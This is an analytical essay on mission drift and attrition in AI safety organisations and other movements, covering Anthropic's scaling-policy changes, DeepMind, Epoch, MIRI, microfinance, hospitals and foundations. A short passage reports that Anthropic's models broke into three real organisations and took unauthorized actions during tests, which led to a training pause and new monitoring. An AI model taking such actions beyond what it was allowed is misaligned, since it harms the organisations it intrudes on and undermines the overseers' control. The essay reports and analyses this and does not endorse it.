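Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon is low. But even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. One company might also be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, considers its highest security level "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

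Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, led the rewriting of the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted companies to work harder on safeguards and to try out practices that governments could later require.

Karnofsky says the old policy partly succeeded at this. Protecting a chatbot against people who try to trick it into helping with biological weapons requires work from many teams, each with its own priorities. The policy gave them a common requirement, and he believes Anthropic would not have built such strong protection without it. His account is some of the best evidence that a written commitment changed how a laboratory used its staff, although he worked on the policy himself.

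However, Karnofsky thought the next levels created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed hackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting their use so much that the effect would be similar. Staff assessing a model therefore had a reason to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold.

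That is a serious problem with the old policy, but it also means that Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it was about to require sacrifices. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival became doubtful at a similar stage. Karnofsky denies that the timing reflected new danger or recent disappointment with regulation, and says he had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. People who joined the company or recommended it to others because of that impression have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

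Anthropic has repeatedly said that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone. Transformer objected that "will not" would be more accurate. That seems right, since Anthropic could stop training frontier models but has decided that the results would be worse. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer that a company that stopped training them would have no real credibility to talk about risks. But university researchers and non-profits such as METR don't train frontier models, and people still listen to them.

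Other critics disagreed about how much had changed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, but accepted that Anthropic had reserved the right to end it. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a pause had always depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thought the company had dropped a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to present harms. On her view, Anthropic has hardly drifted, because its priorities were wrong from the start.

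Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later saw it more favourably. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, its risk reports would cover some models it used only internally, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that it would ever pause. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they suggested that it could at least have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. Without that minimum, outsiders can't easily tell whether the share of the company's resources going to safety is shrinking.

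They would also have to keep up with the revisions. The changelog of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates between April and July 2026, as many as in the policy's first two and a half years.

### Growth and restraint in 2026

Anthropic's commercial interests grew quickly over the same period. Reuters reported in August that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had also raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed for a stock market listing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* treats the listing as imminent. People who buy shares at that price expect rapid growth. Anthropic promised in 2023 to plan for a pause, and a company that had done so could probably survive a year's pause more easily.

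Yet in the week Anthropic dropped the pledge, it refused the Pentagon's demand to be able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal led a senior official to call Dario Amodei a liar. This is good evidence that the company will sacrifice money and political favour for a principle, but not that it will slow down its research.

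In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models operate, and it arranged for METR to carry out an independent review. The pause followed an incident, as OpenAI's did in August, so it is only weak evidence of restraint.

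Amodei meanwhile argued for slowing down the whole industry. The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted governments and developers to decide collectively when to slow AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to external evaluators on its own, according to the news agency ANI. That commitment has some value, but the more demanding parts of the proposal, coordination and global cooperation, depended on others agreeing to them.

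On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in a second essay on pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the essay's proposals for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over AI research completely.

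The November pause is the strongest evidence against drift, because Anthropic held back its main product while preparing to sell shares, even though its own policy didn't clearly require it to. The pause is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument nine months earlier that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe. Karnofsky had allowed for such a pause, writing that it might one day be the best way to raise the alarm.

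A company that pauses releases can still train models and use them for its own research. Anthropic can also decide for itself when to resume releases. Its 2023 pledge covered training as well, which could restart only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic has therefore drifted from its most important promise, even though it has lately been more cautious than its new policy requires.

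### DeepMind's terms of sale

DeepMind was never mainly a safety organisation, although one of its founders, Shane Legg, had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders tried to use the terms of the sale to protect it from commercial pressure. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the board did anything.

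DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those non-profits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to such a structure. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which now develops Google's leading commercial models.

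Google as a whole promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 sale as DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post explaining the change, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

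Hassabis may have had good reasons to change his mind. Still, nobody outside Google could enforce any of these protections, whereas the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 can at least take that company to court. DeepMind still employs a substantial group of alignment researchers, but its parent company can change the laboratory's terms whenever it likes. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

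### Epoch and Mechanize

Losses from small organisations can look different. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes data on trends in AI, such as how much computing power companies use to train their models. Open Philanthropy was its main funder. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced that he was starting a company called Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize aims to automate all work. It began with what almost any definition would count as capabilities work, building simulated office tasks on which AI developers can train their models.

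Some people in AI safety felt their movement had paid for it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, wrote that the news came close to confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work. Grants had also paid the three founders' salaries while they gained expertise and a reputation that would help them attract investors.

Donors did receive the public research on AI trends that they had paid for. Mechanize raised its money from private investors, and there is no public evidence that any grant money went into it. Barnett had already argued publicly that the risks from AI were smaller than most of the safety community believed, so his move was not a sudden break with his stated views.

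Both sides have a point, because they count different investments. Safety donors don't seem to have funded the company, but they did fund its founders' training, just as they fund fellows who later join frontier laboratories. The amount of harm depends on whether other companies would have sold AI developers much the same training tasks. That seems likely, since several already did.

Epoch kept publishing its data, so this is better described as attrition than as mission drift. But Epoch was not fully independent of the industry. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only afterwards. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. A forecasting group that works closely with AI companies will get good data more easily, but its staff will also get more job offers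 and its results will be more useful to developers.

### Organisations that kept their purpose

METR has stayed close to its original purpose of finding out whether AI systems can do dangerous things. It began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, and became independent the following year. It also worked with Karnofsky on the idea behind Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic thanked the team for its advice in 2023. METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It says it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, so it at least doesn't lose income when its findings are unwelcome.

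GovAI, where Williams and Freund published their comparison, began in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and became independent in 2021. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, left for DeepMind, but the organisation kept studying how governments and companies should manage AI. Its independence also protected it when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after a long administrative conflict.

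Neither organisation needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power or sells a product that improves as AI becomes more capable. This may be a better explanation of why they have kept to their original aims than any special virtue of their staff or rules. Both are fairly young, and neither has had to turn down the kind of money that investors offered OpenAI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed much more. For many years its researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of safe AI. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that its main line of research had largely failed, and in early 2024 it announced that it would put public communication and policy first. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 arguing for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI kept its aim of preventing a catastrophe but changed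 its methods because it thought the old ones wouldn't work in time.

Even so, MIRI has not kept to its founding purpose. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years he became convinced that this could be disastrous, and the institute turned to safety. A donor from 2000 who wanted superhuman AI sooner could call this one of the most complete cases of mission drift in the field, though most people in AI safety would say MIRI changed course because it had learned.

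### How common mission drift is

OpenAI and Anthropic are poor guides to how often safety organisations drift, because they attract coverage by being large and famous. Hardly anyone investigates whether a twelve-person research group is still doing what it told donors it would do. A fairer way to estimate the rate is to list organisations first and then check what became of each. The twenty below all had AI safety as a main purpose at some point, though the list is rough and includes only well-known names.

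| What happened | Organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a safety purpose | MIRI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, GovAI, AI Safety Camp, MATS, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, BlueDot Impact, METR, Palisade Research | 14 |
| Closed | Future of Humanity Institute | 1 |
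| Disputed | Ought, Conjecture, Epoch | 3 |
| Moved substantially towards commerce or dropped a central safety promise | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |

Ought moved its research assistant, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023. Conjecture started as an alignment laboratory and later developed commercial products. Epoch is in the same row because of Mechanize and FrontierMath, although a stricter definition would exclude it.

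About 10% of these organisations by number have drifted, or 25% including the disputed cases. Even in a random sample, two cases out of twenty would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 1% to 32%, and this list is not random. It probably omits small organisations that closed or drifted quietly. Critics of BlueDot or MATS might also object that both send people to frontier laboratories.

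The organisations have about 150 years of work between them, not counting the years after an organisation's first clear change of direction. Two cases in 150 years is a rate of about 1.3% a year, and five cases is about 3.3%. Both rates are well above Dickens's guess of 0.5% a year for long-lived institutions and well below his 10% for individuals. At these rates, between 60% and 82% of a group of new safety organisations would still be following their original direction after fifteen years, if none closed.

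The result reverses when organisations are weighted by size. If OpenAI and Anthropic employ 3,000 people each, which is probably too low, and the other eighteen average 40, the two companies have about 90% of all staff. Money is even more concentrated. Anthropic's $65 billion and the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, according to Transformer, total $175 billion. If the other eighteen had each spent $20 million a year for ten years, which is far more than most of them have, their total would be $3.6 billion. On those assumptions, about 98% of the money went to the two organisations that drifted.

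Drift and size are linked because becoming commercial often allows an organisation to grow. Nearly all of that $175 billion came from investors who wanted a return and would never have given it to a safety charity. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was less than one five-thousandth of that sum. A donor who funds twenty small safety organisations can therefore expect most of them to keep to their original mission, and still find that the one that becomes a giant company matters more than all the others together.

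## Comparisons with other movements and mission-driven organisations

Other movements have lost members, and some charities have turned into businesses. Sociologists and economists have followed some of these cases for decades, much longer than anyone has followed effective altruists or AI safety researchers.

### Freedom Summer, twenty years on

In the summer of 1964, about a thousand volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, went to Mississippi to help black residents register to vote. Four participants died, and attackers beat 80 others. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the original applications in an Atlanta archive, including 720 from participants and 239 from people who withdrew before the summer. He sent questionnaires to the applicants he could trace and interviewed 40 people from each group, according to Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer.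 Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a French review of his book. He received replies from 212 volunteers and 118 people who had withdrawn, according to the university course notes *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008).

About twenty years after that summer, half the volunteers who replied were still politically active. At a constant rate, that is a loss of 3.4% a year, similar to the losses among well-connected effective altruists. But only 29% of the 720 volunteers replied, and those who still cared about politics may have been easier to find and more willing to answer. If none of those who didn't reply were still active, the true share was 15% and the loss was about 9% a year.

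Many volunteers went on to join the student, anti-war and feminist movements. McAdam thought this was partly because the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, whose black organisers had started the project, turned against having white members soon afterwards. He counted volunteers in these other movements as still active. If he had counted only those still working on civil rights, he would have found a much larger loss.

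The applicants who withdrew provide a comparison group for examining whether the summer itself changed people. The two groups looked much alike on their application forms, but twenty years later 70% of the volunteers belonged to a political organisation, compared with 50% of those who withdrew. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, since McAdam had found earlier that applicants with more experience of activism and more contacts in the movement were more likely to go.

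Volunteers who were in touch with more fellow volunteers in 1970 were also more active later, as we would expect from Todd's view of social ties. Their commitment had personal downsides: only half of the volunteers were married when McAdam surveyed them, compared with 72% of those who had withdrawn, and the volunteers were twice as likely to be unemployed.

McAdam found a very different pattern at Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in poor areas for two years. He discussed the "curious contrast" in a lecture described in Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*. In *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service* (2009), he and Cynthia Brandt compared people who completed the two years with those who dropped out and those who turned down a place. Those who completed the programme expressed more civic commitment but tended to do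 less than those who turned down a place.

A paid, selective fellowship that looks good on a CV has more in common with Teach For America than with the dangerous work of Freedom Summer in Mississippi. Its organisers shouldn't assume that taking part will make people more committed to the cause. They could test this as McAdam did, by following people who decline an offer as well as those who accept.

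### Leaving and coming back

Most activists never do anything as demanding as Freedom Summer. In *Patterns of Protest*, Corrigall-Brown (2011) studied more ordinary participants, using interviews with members of four organisations and a national survey of people who finished high school in 1965. The survey reached 935 of them in all four rounds between 1965 and 1997. People who stopped taking part were more likely to move to another group or return after a break than to give up for good. More educated people were particularly likely to come and go rather than drop out altogether, which is encouraging for a field as highly educated as AI safety.

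A yearly rate of loss is hard to estimate from these data because the surveys were 8 to 15 years apart. Between surveys, someone could leave and return without the researchers noticing, or leave twice and be counted as leaving only once.

Even if only a small share of former members return each year, the effect over time is large. If 10% of active members leave each year and nobody comes back, about two of ten trainees are still active after fifteen years. If instead 5% of those who have left come back each year, about four are. A study that stops following people when they first leave would miss the two who left and came back. In a fast-moving technical field, though, someone who returns after six years may need a lot of retraining.

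Simiti's *Disengaging from political activism* (2024) reviewed research on why activists leave. It found that the life changes that worried Todd, such as full-time work, marriage and family responsibilities, sometimes reduce activism, sometimes increase it and sometimes make no difference. People seem more likely to drift away if their activism has little connection with their family, studies or work.

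Friendship can also work against a movement, as Simiti cites research showing that members become more likely to leave when others do, especially their friends. Walgrave et al. (2006), in *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles*, observe that people sometimes leave a movement in large numbers at once, and at other times leave haphazardly while newcomers replace them. Close ties may therefore reduce departures in ordinary years but worsen the losses when many people leave at once. The cohort studies of effective altruism all come from quiet years, so they would have picked up only the benefit.

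### Vegetarians and churchgoers

A vegetarian diet resembles a giving pledge more than a job in AI safety, because the diet and the pledge are both personal commitments that people can drop without telling anyone. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that vegetarians keep to the diet for an average of 3.9 to 7.2 years. If the same proportion of those remaining quit each year, that proportion is one divided by the average, or 14% to 26%, and 53% to 77% quit within five years.

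One early comparison with effective altruism misread this estimate by presenting the yearly rates of 14% and 26% as five-year losses, which made vegetarians look much more persistent than they are. People have also mistaken the average for the typical case. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that current vegetarians will spend a total of 32 to 49 years as vegetarians, and a few such people can raise the average a great deal.

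For example, if 84 out of 100 people give up after six months and the other 16 continue for forty years, the average is 6.8 years. A constant dropout rate based on that average would imply a five-year loss of 55%, but the actual loss is 84%. Such heavy early losses are plausible. In a 2014 survey of more than 11,000 American adults, the research group now called Faunalytics found about five former vegetarians and vegans for every current one. About half of the former ones had lasted less than a year. More than a third of them were interested in trying again, so some of these losses may also be temporary.

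In another comparison, the rate of loss depends on how much church involvement counts as staying. A survey of young adults from the youth groups of large Southern Baptist churches identified those who had been most committed as teenagers. Of these, 42% no longer reported high involvement, but only 8% reported less than moderate involvement. After adjustment for how long ago they had turned 18, the yearly loss is 14.5% by the first standard and about 2% by the second. The researchers also recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, where people who had left would be hard to find.

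| Group | What counted as a loss | Period | Share lost | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Summer volunteers who replied | No longer politically active | About 20 years | 50% | 3.4% |
| All 720 volunteers, if nobody else was active | Same | About 20 years | 85% | 9.1% |
| Vegetarians, at a constant rate | No longer vegetarian | 5 years | 53–77% | 14–26% |
| Committed members of church youth groups | No longer highly involved | Up to 9 years | 42% | 14.5% |
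| The same people | Neither highly nor moderately involved | Up to 9 years | 8% | about 2% |

Effective altruism is neither unusually good nor unusually bad at keeping people. Its staff leave at rates similar to those of the Freedom Summer volunteers. Among pledgers who have started recording donations, about 13% stop each year, a retention rate close to the higher estimate for vegetarians. The evidence is too rough for a finer ranking, but it makes it unlikely that the movement has a special flaw that drives people away, or that its members are so committed that a planner can ignore departures.

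### Leaders who serve the organisation

The German sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic explanation of mission drift in *Political Parties* (1911). He argued that a large movement needs full-time officials, who become hard to replace because they acquire skills, contacts and control of information that ordinary members lack. Since the officials owe their income and standing to the organisation, they start to avoid anything that might endanger it, even when its aims require a risk. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

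Michels's main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which had spent years opposing militarism. Three years after the book appeared, the party's members of parliament voted 78 to 14 among themselves to support borrowing for the First World War. Many feared that the government would otherwise suppress the party, as Michels might have predicted, but many also believed Germany was defending itself against Russia, and it is impossible to tell from the vote alone how much each motive mattered.

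Other organisations have avoided or reversed this drift. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for power and voted each other out. *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), by Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman, examines local unions in northern California, some of which had become cautious and then returned to aggressive recruiting. The change usually followed pressure from the national union and an internal crisis that brought in new leaders, some with experience in other movements. These cases disprove the iron law of oligarchy, but because they were hand-picked, they don't show how common exceptions are.

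Michels's theory only partly fits OpenAI. He thought leaders could drift because ordinary members were passive and grateful, but OpenAI's staff took an active part in the 2023 board crisis. Their jobs and shares gave them the same interest in the organisation's survival that Michels had attributed to leaders. A board that wants to resist drift may therefore have to win over the staff as well as control the executives.

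### Procedures and new goals

Drift can also start with people who follow the rules faithfully. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how an organisation writes rules to serve a purpose, rewards its staff for following them, and ends up with staff who treat the rules as the purpose. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot on an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused him American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

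Targets can have the same effect. The United States government used to reward job-training centres partly according to whether their trainees had jobs, and what they earned, soon after leaving. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared these measures with the results of a randomised trial of the same programme. The short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the training's long-term effect on earnings. A centre could earn rewards by admitting people who would have found work anyway.

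AI safety fellowships publish similar figures, such as the share of alumni working in the field. If donors reward a high share, a fellowship has a reason to admit people who were already on their way into AI safety. Its managers might do this without noticing any change in their aims.

Some organisations replace their goal openly. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it helped to pay for the vaccine that proved effective in 1955. *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills's study of the foundation's volunteers, found that many valued the organisation and its way of working as well as the fight against polio. Sills expected the foundation to find a new purpose once it had achieved its original one. In 1958 it took up birth defects, and it still works on the health of mothers and babies under the name March of Dimes.

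Some organisations adapt badly when they lose their original purpose. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost its main cause once the government introduced Social Security. Sheldon Messinger found in *Organizational Transformation* (1955) that the movement lost well over 90% of its members within about fifteen years, while its remaining leaders turned to selling vitamins and other products to raise money.

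The polio donors had little reason to complain, because they got their vaccine before the organisation changed its goal. A safety organisation is unlikely to reach such a clear end point, since a more capable AI system can always bring new risks. It is more likely to change its goal because its methods have failed, as MIRI did, or because something else is easier to fund.

### The pull of paying customers

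Microfinance has produced the best statistical evidence on commercial drift. Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people who cannot borrow from ordinary banks. Many began as charities and later tried to fund themselves from the interest they charged. A large loan costs little more to administer than a small one, so a lender that needs a profit has a reason to move to richer customers.

Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm tested for this in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using eleven years of data on hundreds of lenders in many countries. They treated a rise in average loan size as the main sign of drift, and also looked for shifts towards urban customers and individual loans. Group loans, where members vouch for one another, are a common way of reaching people without collateral. They found none of these changes in the industry as a whole.

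Lenders still faced pressure to drift, as their average loan tended to grow when profit or costs per customer rose. A lender that became more efficient could therefore keep serving poor people while covering its expenses, so commercial income didn't have to cause drift. The sample was favourable, however, because it included only lenders that had undergone an outside rating.

Loans can also stay small while a lender changes in a way that matters more to borrowers. Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity and became a company in 2000. It kept making small loans, mostly to women, and its number of borrowers grew about tenfold between 2000 and 2006. But it charged them about 100% a year, including tax. In 2007 its owners sold around 30% of the shares for roughly $450 million, after an original investment of about $6 million. Muhammad Yunus, who had founded the microfinance lender Grameen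 Bank, accused it of behaving like the moneylenders it was supposed to replace. Mersland and Strøm's test would probably have missed what he objected to, because the loans stayed small. Compartamos's defenders pointed out that it had reached far more people than a charity could, and that much of the money from the sale went to non-profit and public shareholders.

Hospitals allow a comparison between organisations that changed their legal form and similar ones that didn't. In *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found that when American hospitals became for-profit, profits rose, staffing fell and more patients died in the first year or two. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. In *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (2014),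 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted in a later period with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Those that converted had better finances, but death rates and the share of poor patients did not differ between the two groups.

The later study is larger and has a better comparison group, so conversion probably does less harm than critics fear, at least where outsiders can measure the results. Picone and colleagues expected hospitals to cut the kinds of quality that patients could not easily see, and most safety work at an AI laboratory is similarly hard for outsiders to see.

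### Whether foundations keep to donors' wishes

A foundation with an endowment has no customers to please and no need to raise money, so it should find it easier to keep its purpose. American law also encourages this, but it protects the money better than the purpose. Galle (2016) explains in *Pay It Forward?* that managers have a legal duty to respect donors who want their gifts to last for ever. In more than a dozen states, the law presumes that managers have failed in this duty if they spend more than about 7% of the assets in a year.

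Galle analysed more than 200,000 yearly records of private foundations and found that these laws significantly slowed spending in the states that passed them. So a legal rule can change what a foundation does, at least when it sets a number that anyone can check. A rule requiring an organisation to stay true to its founder's vision is much harder to enforce.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether trustees may depart from a donor's instructions. Albert Barnes, an American art collector, required that his paintings stay where they hung in his gallery outside Philadelphia. In 2004 a judge allowed the trustees to move them to the city centre because the foundation was short of money. Beryl Buck left her estate for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in California, and its oil shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. When the trustees asked to spend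 some of the money in poorer counties nearby, a court refused in 1986. The money stayed in Marin, though many people would say it could have done more good elsewhere.

These disputes are a poor sample because usually only a state's attorney general or a few people close to a foundation can sue it. A foundation that slowly reinterprets a vague purpose may never face a challenge. Nobody seems to have compared a representative sample of foundations with their founding documents, so Dickens's guess of 0.5% a year for institutions remains untested.

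Galle also gives reasons to doubt that holding on to money best serves a cause. A foundation that delays spending loses the chance to learn from early projects, and the longer it waits, the less its donor's aims may match society's needs. He argues that a foundation with useful expertise can raise new money, which would require it to show that it still deserves support. But this could replace one kind of drift with another, since new donors will have their own aims.

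He does accept that a charity may sensibly save for a time of great need if it can then spend freely. People saving for the arrival of transformative AI have much the same plan, but they could have trouble carrying it out if their fund were a permanent endowment in a state with a 7% limit. Without investment returns, a fund that spends 7% of what remains each year takes almost ten years to spend half its money, which is far too slow for anyone who expects the crucial period to last two or three years.

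### The record of legal safeguards

Foundation ownership has a longer record in Denmark than in AI. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned Danish companies survived longer and changed their managers less often than others. One such foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. In late 2025, after a disagreement, the foundation replaced the company's chair and most of the independent directors without a staff revolt.

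So a charitable foundation can control a very large listed company in practice as well as on paper. But the disagreement was partly about how quickly the company should respond to weak sales, and a foundation that removes directors to improve a business will meet less resistance than one that removes them to slow it down.

Benefit corporations provide weaker protection. In Delaware, shareholders can sue one for neglecting its public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue. A majority of shareholders can also vote to give up the status, much as a large enough majority can rewrite the rules of Anthropic's trust.

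Private certification has similar limits. The online marketplace Etsy held a certificate for social and environmental standards when it listed on the stock market in 2015. Keeping the certificate required Etsy to become a benefit corporation. In 2017, under pressure from investors, Etsy replaced its chief executive and let the certificate lapse.

British building societies, which were mortgage lenders owned by their customers, offer a better model. The customers could vote to turn a society into an ordinary company and receive free shares worth hundreds of pounds or more. Ten societies converted or sold themselves to banks between 1989 and 2000, and by 2009 none of the ten was still an independent bank. In 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining society, began requiring new members to give any such windfall to charity. Its members narrowly rejected conversion the next year, when most could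 still have kept the money, so the rule can't explain that vote. But the rule meant that fewer and fewer members stood to gain from a later conversion, and Nationwide is still owned by its customers.

OpenAI's former profit cap had a similar purpose, but the building societies had an advantage because they didn't need outside investors and could impose the rule on people who only wanted a savings account. OpenAI had to offer its investors and staff enough to attract them.

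Closing dates are the surest protection against drift, because they leave trustees with no money to redirect later. Supporters of closing dates like to cite two successes. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune in the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948 after helping to build thousands of schools for black children in the South. John Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, had watched the Ford Foundation move away from its founding family's views and wanted his own foundation to finish within a generation. It closed in 2005.

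A closing date limits a fund's drift, but it also ends the growth that the compounding argument depends on. A fund that closes in 2040 cannot help if the important decisions come in 2045. A safety donor could instead let the fund continue only if an independent panel agrees every five years that it still serves its purpose. This would keep the option of waiting, though the panel could drift too.

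### Where the comparisons fit badly

AI laboratories differ most from these older cases in how much money they need. The original investment in Compartamos was about $6 million, while OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure. A microfinance lender that wants to avoid drift can grow slowly on its own profits, but an AI laboratory that tried this would soon fall behind the leading developers.

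Novo Nordisk also resembles OpenAI less than its ownership suggests, because it has paid for most of its growth out of profits, while OpenAI has to keep selling shares. If new shares made up 10% of the company each year, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to about 15% in five years. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, but those directors would depend more and more on investors who could withhold the next round of funding.

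Legal protection is harder when an organisation and its technology change quickly. Compartamos took 17 years to go from charity to stock market listing, while OpenAI applied to list after less than eleven. The attorneys general spent a year negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, which is quick for a legal dispute, but an AI laboratory can release several new models in that time.

The people who pay a microfinance lender or a hospital are largely those it was founded to help, so gaining customers can advance its mission. An AI laboratory's customers pay for useful products, but the risks it was supposed to reduce fall on everyone. Regulators can also count deaths in a hospital after it converts and step in if they rise. With an AI company, they may get no such warning, or get it too late, so the mild results of the later hospital study are not very reassuring.

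Smaller safety organisations have much more in common with the older cases. A training programme with twelve staff and two main donors has no shareholders but must meet targets, so the American job-training centres are a better guide than OpenAI to how it might drift.

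## How much of the growth do the losses remove?

AI safety has grown quickly, even though some people and organisations have left the field or changed course. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the fullest count. It lists every organisation he could find, with its founding year and estimated staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one). He estimated that by September 2025 about 600 people did technical work and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By fitting curves to the data since 2010, he estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%.

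In his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers in 2022. Going from 400 to 1,100 people in three years takes growth of 40% a year, well above either fitted rate. Over fifteen years, 1,100 people would grow to about 19,000 at 21% a year and about 171,000 at 40%.

### Why the growth rates disagree

Much of the gap arises because McAleese counted different groups in 2022 and 2025. In 2022 he counted only researchers, but his 2025 list includes campaigners at Pause AI and an estimated 50 people at the European AI Office, so the non-technical total rose fivefold. The 2022 non-technical total of 100 was also uncertain, since one reader who went through the organisations suggested about 55.

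The fitted rates, by contrast, understate growth because the data behind them make the early field look too large. For simplicity, McAleese gave each organisation its present number of staff in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began.

Applying that method to 2022 gives about 680 people at organisations in McAleese's tables that already existed that year, compared with his original count of 400. Growth from 680 to about 1,090, the tables' total for 2025, is only 17% a year. That rate must be too low, because it assumes that none of those organisations expanded in three years. The true rate is probably between 17% and 40%.

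An estimate of about 25% annual growth seems reasonable for technical work. The two technical counts, 300 and 600, imply 26%, and in *AI safety undervalues founders* Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year. The two estimates aren't independent, because Kidd shared data on organisations with McAleese.

The count of closures is another weak point. McAleese lists 67 of his 70 technical organisations as still active, and all three closures date from 2024. One is MIRI's technical research, and MIRI reappears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group. The 70 organisations have a combined age of about 280 years. At the 4% annual closure rate that Hoeijmakers took from American non-profits, about eleven would have closed instead of three.

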